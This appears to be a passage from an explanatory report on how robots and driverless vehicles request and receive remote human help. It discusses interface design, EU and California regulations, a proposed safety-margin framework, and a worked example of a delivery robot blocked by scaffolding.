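A designer can let people choose among complete routes, set limits, edit a route, stop the robot or take over. In the earlier experiments, people did well when they made a few choices and left the detailed search to the planner. Edits based on wrong costs sometimes made routes worse. A good default would be to offer a few complete routes and a way to enter facts such as a closed street, and to keep detailed editing for people with time and reliable information. This advice combines results from quite different tasks, so it is less certain than the individual findings.

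The law may limit designers' options. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without constant input from an operator. It excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law but probably covers many warehouse and delivery robots.

Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor them remotely without watching all the time. It must show the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them when they need to intervene. Supervisors may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must carry out its own safety functions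 even when it receives a remote order, and must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

On a plain reading of the regulation, a supervisor could not use this function to place waypoints around an obstacle, as participants did with Spot. The regulation treats someone who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and it sets separate requirements for remote-controlled machines. A manufacturer that wants supervisors to redraw routes may therefore have to provide a separate mode. The restriction protects bystanders from hasty edits, but it may also make it harder for a supervisor to give the planner information it lacks.

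California's rules for driverless cars allow remote staff to do more. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department aligned its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers with the April 2021 version of SAE's J3016 standard, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

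California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a remote assistant to give a vehicle advice and new goals or tasks, but it defines anyone who does even part of the driving in real time as a remote driver.

| Requirement for testing | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
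| Licence | A valid driver's licence | A valid licence for the past three years, with limits on past violations and crashes |
| Individual state permit | No | Yes |
| Ability to stop the car | Yes | Yes |

The section on remote assistants doesn't specify where the licence must come from, so it doesn't clearly settle the argument over Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. The certification rule could help prevent mistakes by staff who don't know how to handle a particular kind of request, but it would do less to stop someone who knows what a school bus looks like from misreading the picture.

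### What happens when nobody answers?

A robot still has to act when it asks a person for help and gets no answer. A driverless car may stop in a minimal-risk condition, but a stopped car can still block an ambulance or cause a collision behind it. California's rules require a remote assistant to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path, which may be a busy lane. Designers therefore need to decide where a robot should stop as well as when.

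Designers also need to plan for slow answers from remote assistants. California requires manufacturers to explain how they decide how many remote assistants must be available, but the section of its rules on remote assistants sets no minimum number or maximum response time. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, location and speed when public safety requires it. A limit on fleet size could help if a company had too few assistants to handle a surge in requests.

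The Spot experiment shows how to train a robot when to request help, but offers little guidance on what it should do if no one answers. The learned policy could only continue alone or request help. If the robot requested help, got none and remained stuck, the training scheme still rewarded the request because it had been justified. The simulated supervisors also responded to every request immediately.

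Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a more general approach. Their framework, from October 2026, has three requirements: a robot should keep physical risk within limits, people should be able to anticipate what it will do, and their expectations should match its real abilities. For the first requirement, the robot predicts a safety margin for each action it could take. If the concern is the force of a contact, the margin is

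safety margin = 1 − predicted force ÷ maximum acceptable force

With a limit of 100 newtons, a predicted force of 80 gives a margin of 0.2, and a force of 120 gives −0.2. Because predictions can be wrong, the robot uses a cautious estimate of the margin, set low enough that the real margin falls below it in no more than, say, 5% of trials. The robot should take only actions whose cautious estimate is above zero. If no action qualifies, it should switch to a fallback its designers defined in advance.

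Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend that the fallback be simple and easy to recognize. Designers should measure the smallest safety margin during recovery and how long the robot takes to become safe again, and separately report the trials in which it never does. These measurements are useful because the fallback can itself be unsafe.

These are proposals, and the researchers did not test a robot built to the whole framework. Their main example, a humanoid robot that hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, is only an illustration. Some recommendations have experimental support. In one study they cite, people obeyed irreversible or privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. This supports their advice to record how often people override a robot as well as how much they say they trust it. The study doesn't show that following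 the framework would improve people's overrides.

One of the proposed measures could also mislead designers. It estimates how predictable people find a motion by multiplying how common the motion is in human demonstrations by the probability that nobody intervenes when the robot makes it. Suppose path A accounts for 60% of demonstrations and path B for 40%, while people let the robot take A half the time and B 90% of the time. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so B counts as more predictable. But people may interrupt A because it goes through a puddle, even though they expected the robot to take it. Pagliarani and colleagues say designers should check such estimates against people's own reports of surprise.

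### A delivery robot on a blocked pavement

Suppose a delivery robot comes to scaffolding that covers the pavement. There is a passage underneath, but the planner can't determine whether it is open to the public. The robot could also go back to a crossing and use the opposite pavement, which would take six minutes longer.

The designer first has to decide whether this justifies a request. With the simpler rule from the Spot study, and some invented predictions, the robot would respond to different obstacles as follows:

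| Obstacle | Predicted progress alone | Predicted benefit of help | Request help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting for a bus | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| Scaffolding with a passage | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Flood on both pavements | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

Asking about the scaffolding makes sense because a person looking through the camera may be able to read a sign at the entrance. The bus queue will probably clear, so it is also sensible not to ask about it. But the rule fails in the flood, when someone may have to collect the robot. Designers could add a second rule to report any robot that has made no progress for five minutes, whether or not remote help seems useful.

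The supervisor should see the camera image, both complete routes with their times, and a stop button. If the passage is closed, they should be able to mark it on the shared map so that the next ten robots don't send the same question. The company can also ban the robot from travelling along the road, so that a hurried supervisor can't send it into traffic to get around the scaffolding. In the EU, the supervisory function might not let the supervisor choose the route. The planner might then have to choose the opposite pavement itself, leaving the supervisor to stop or restart the robot.

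If nobody answers its request within 30 seconds, the robot should move to the wall, if its sensors show that the way is clear, and signal that it is waiting. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a 1.8-metre pavement leaves only 60 centimetres on each side, which is too narrow for many wheelchairs. Stopping against the wall leaves 1.2 metres on one side. After another two minutes, the robot could take the opposite pavement if that route is within its limits. These times are guesses, and the company should test them by deliberately leaving some requests unanswered and recording how often the robot gets in people's way.

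The supervisor's answer may still arrive late. If the robot is halfway across the road when the supervisor replies that the passage is open, it should finish crossing rather than turn round in traffic to save a few minutes. It should then work out whether going back would still be quicker. If the supervisor instead presses stop because a cyclist is about to pass in front of the robot, it should brake at once, then clear the road as soon as the cyclist has gone.
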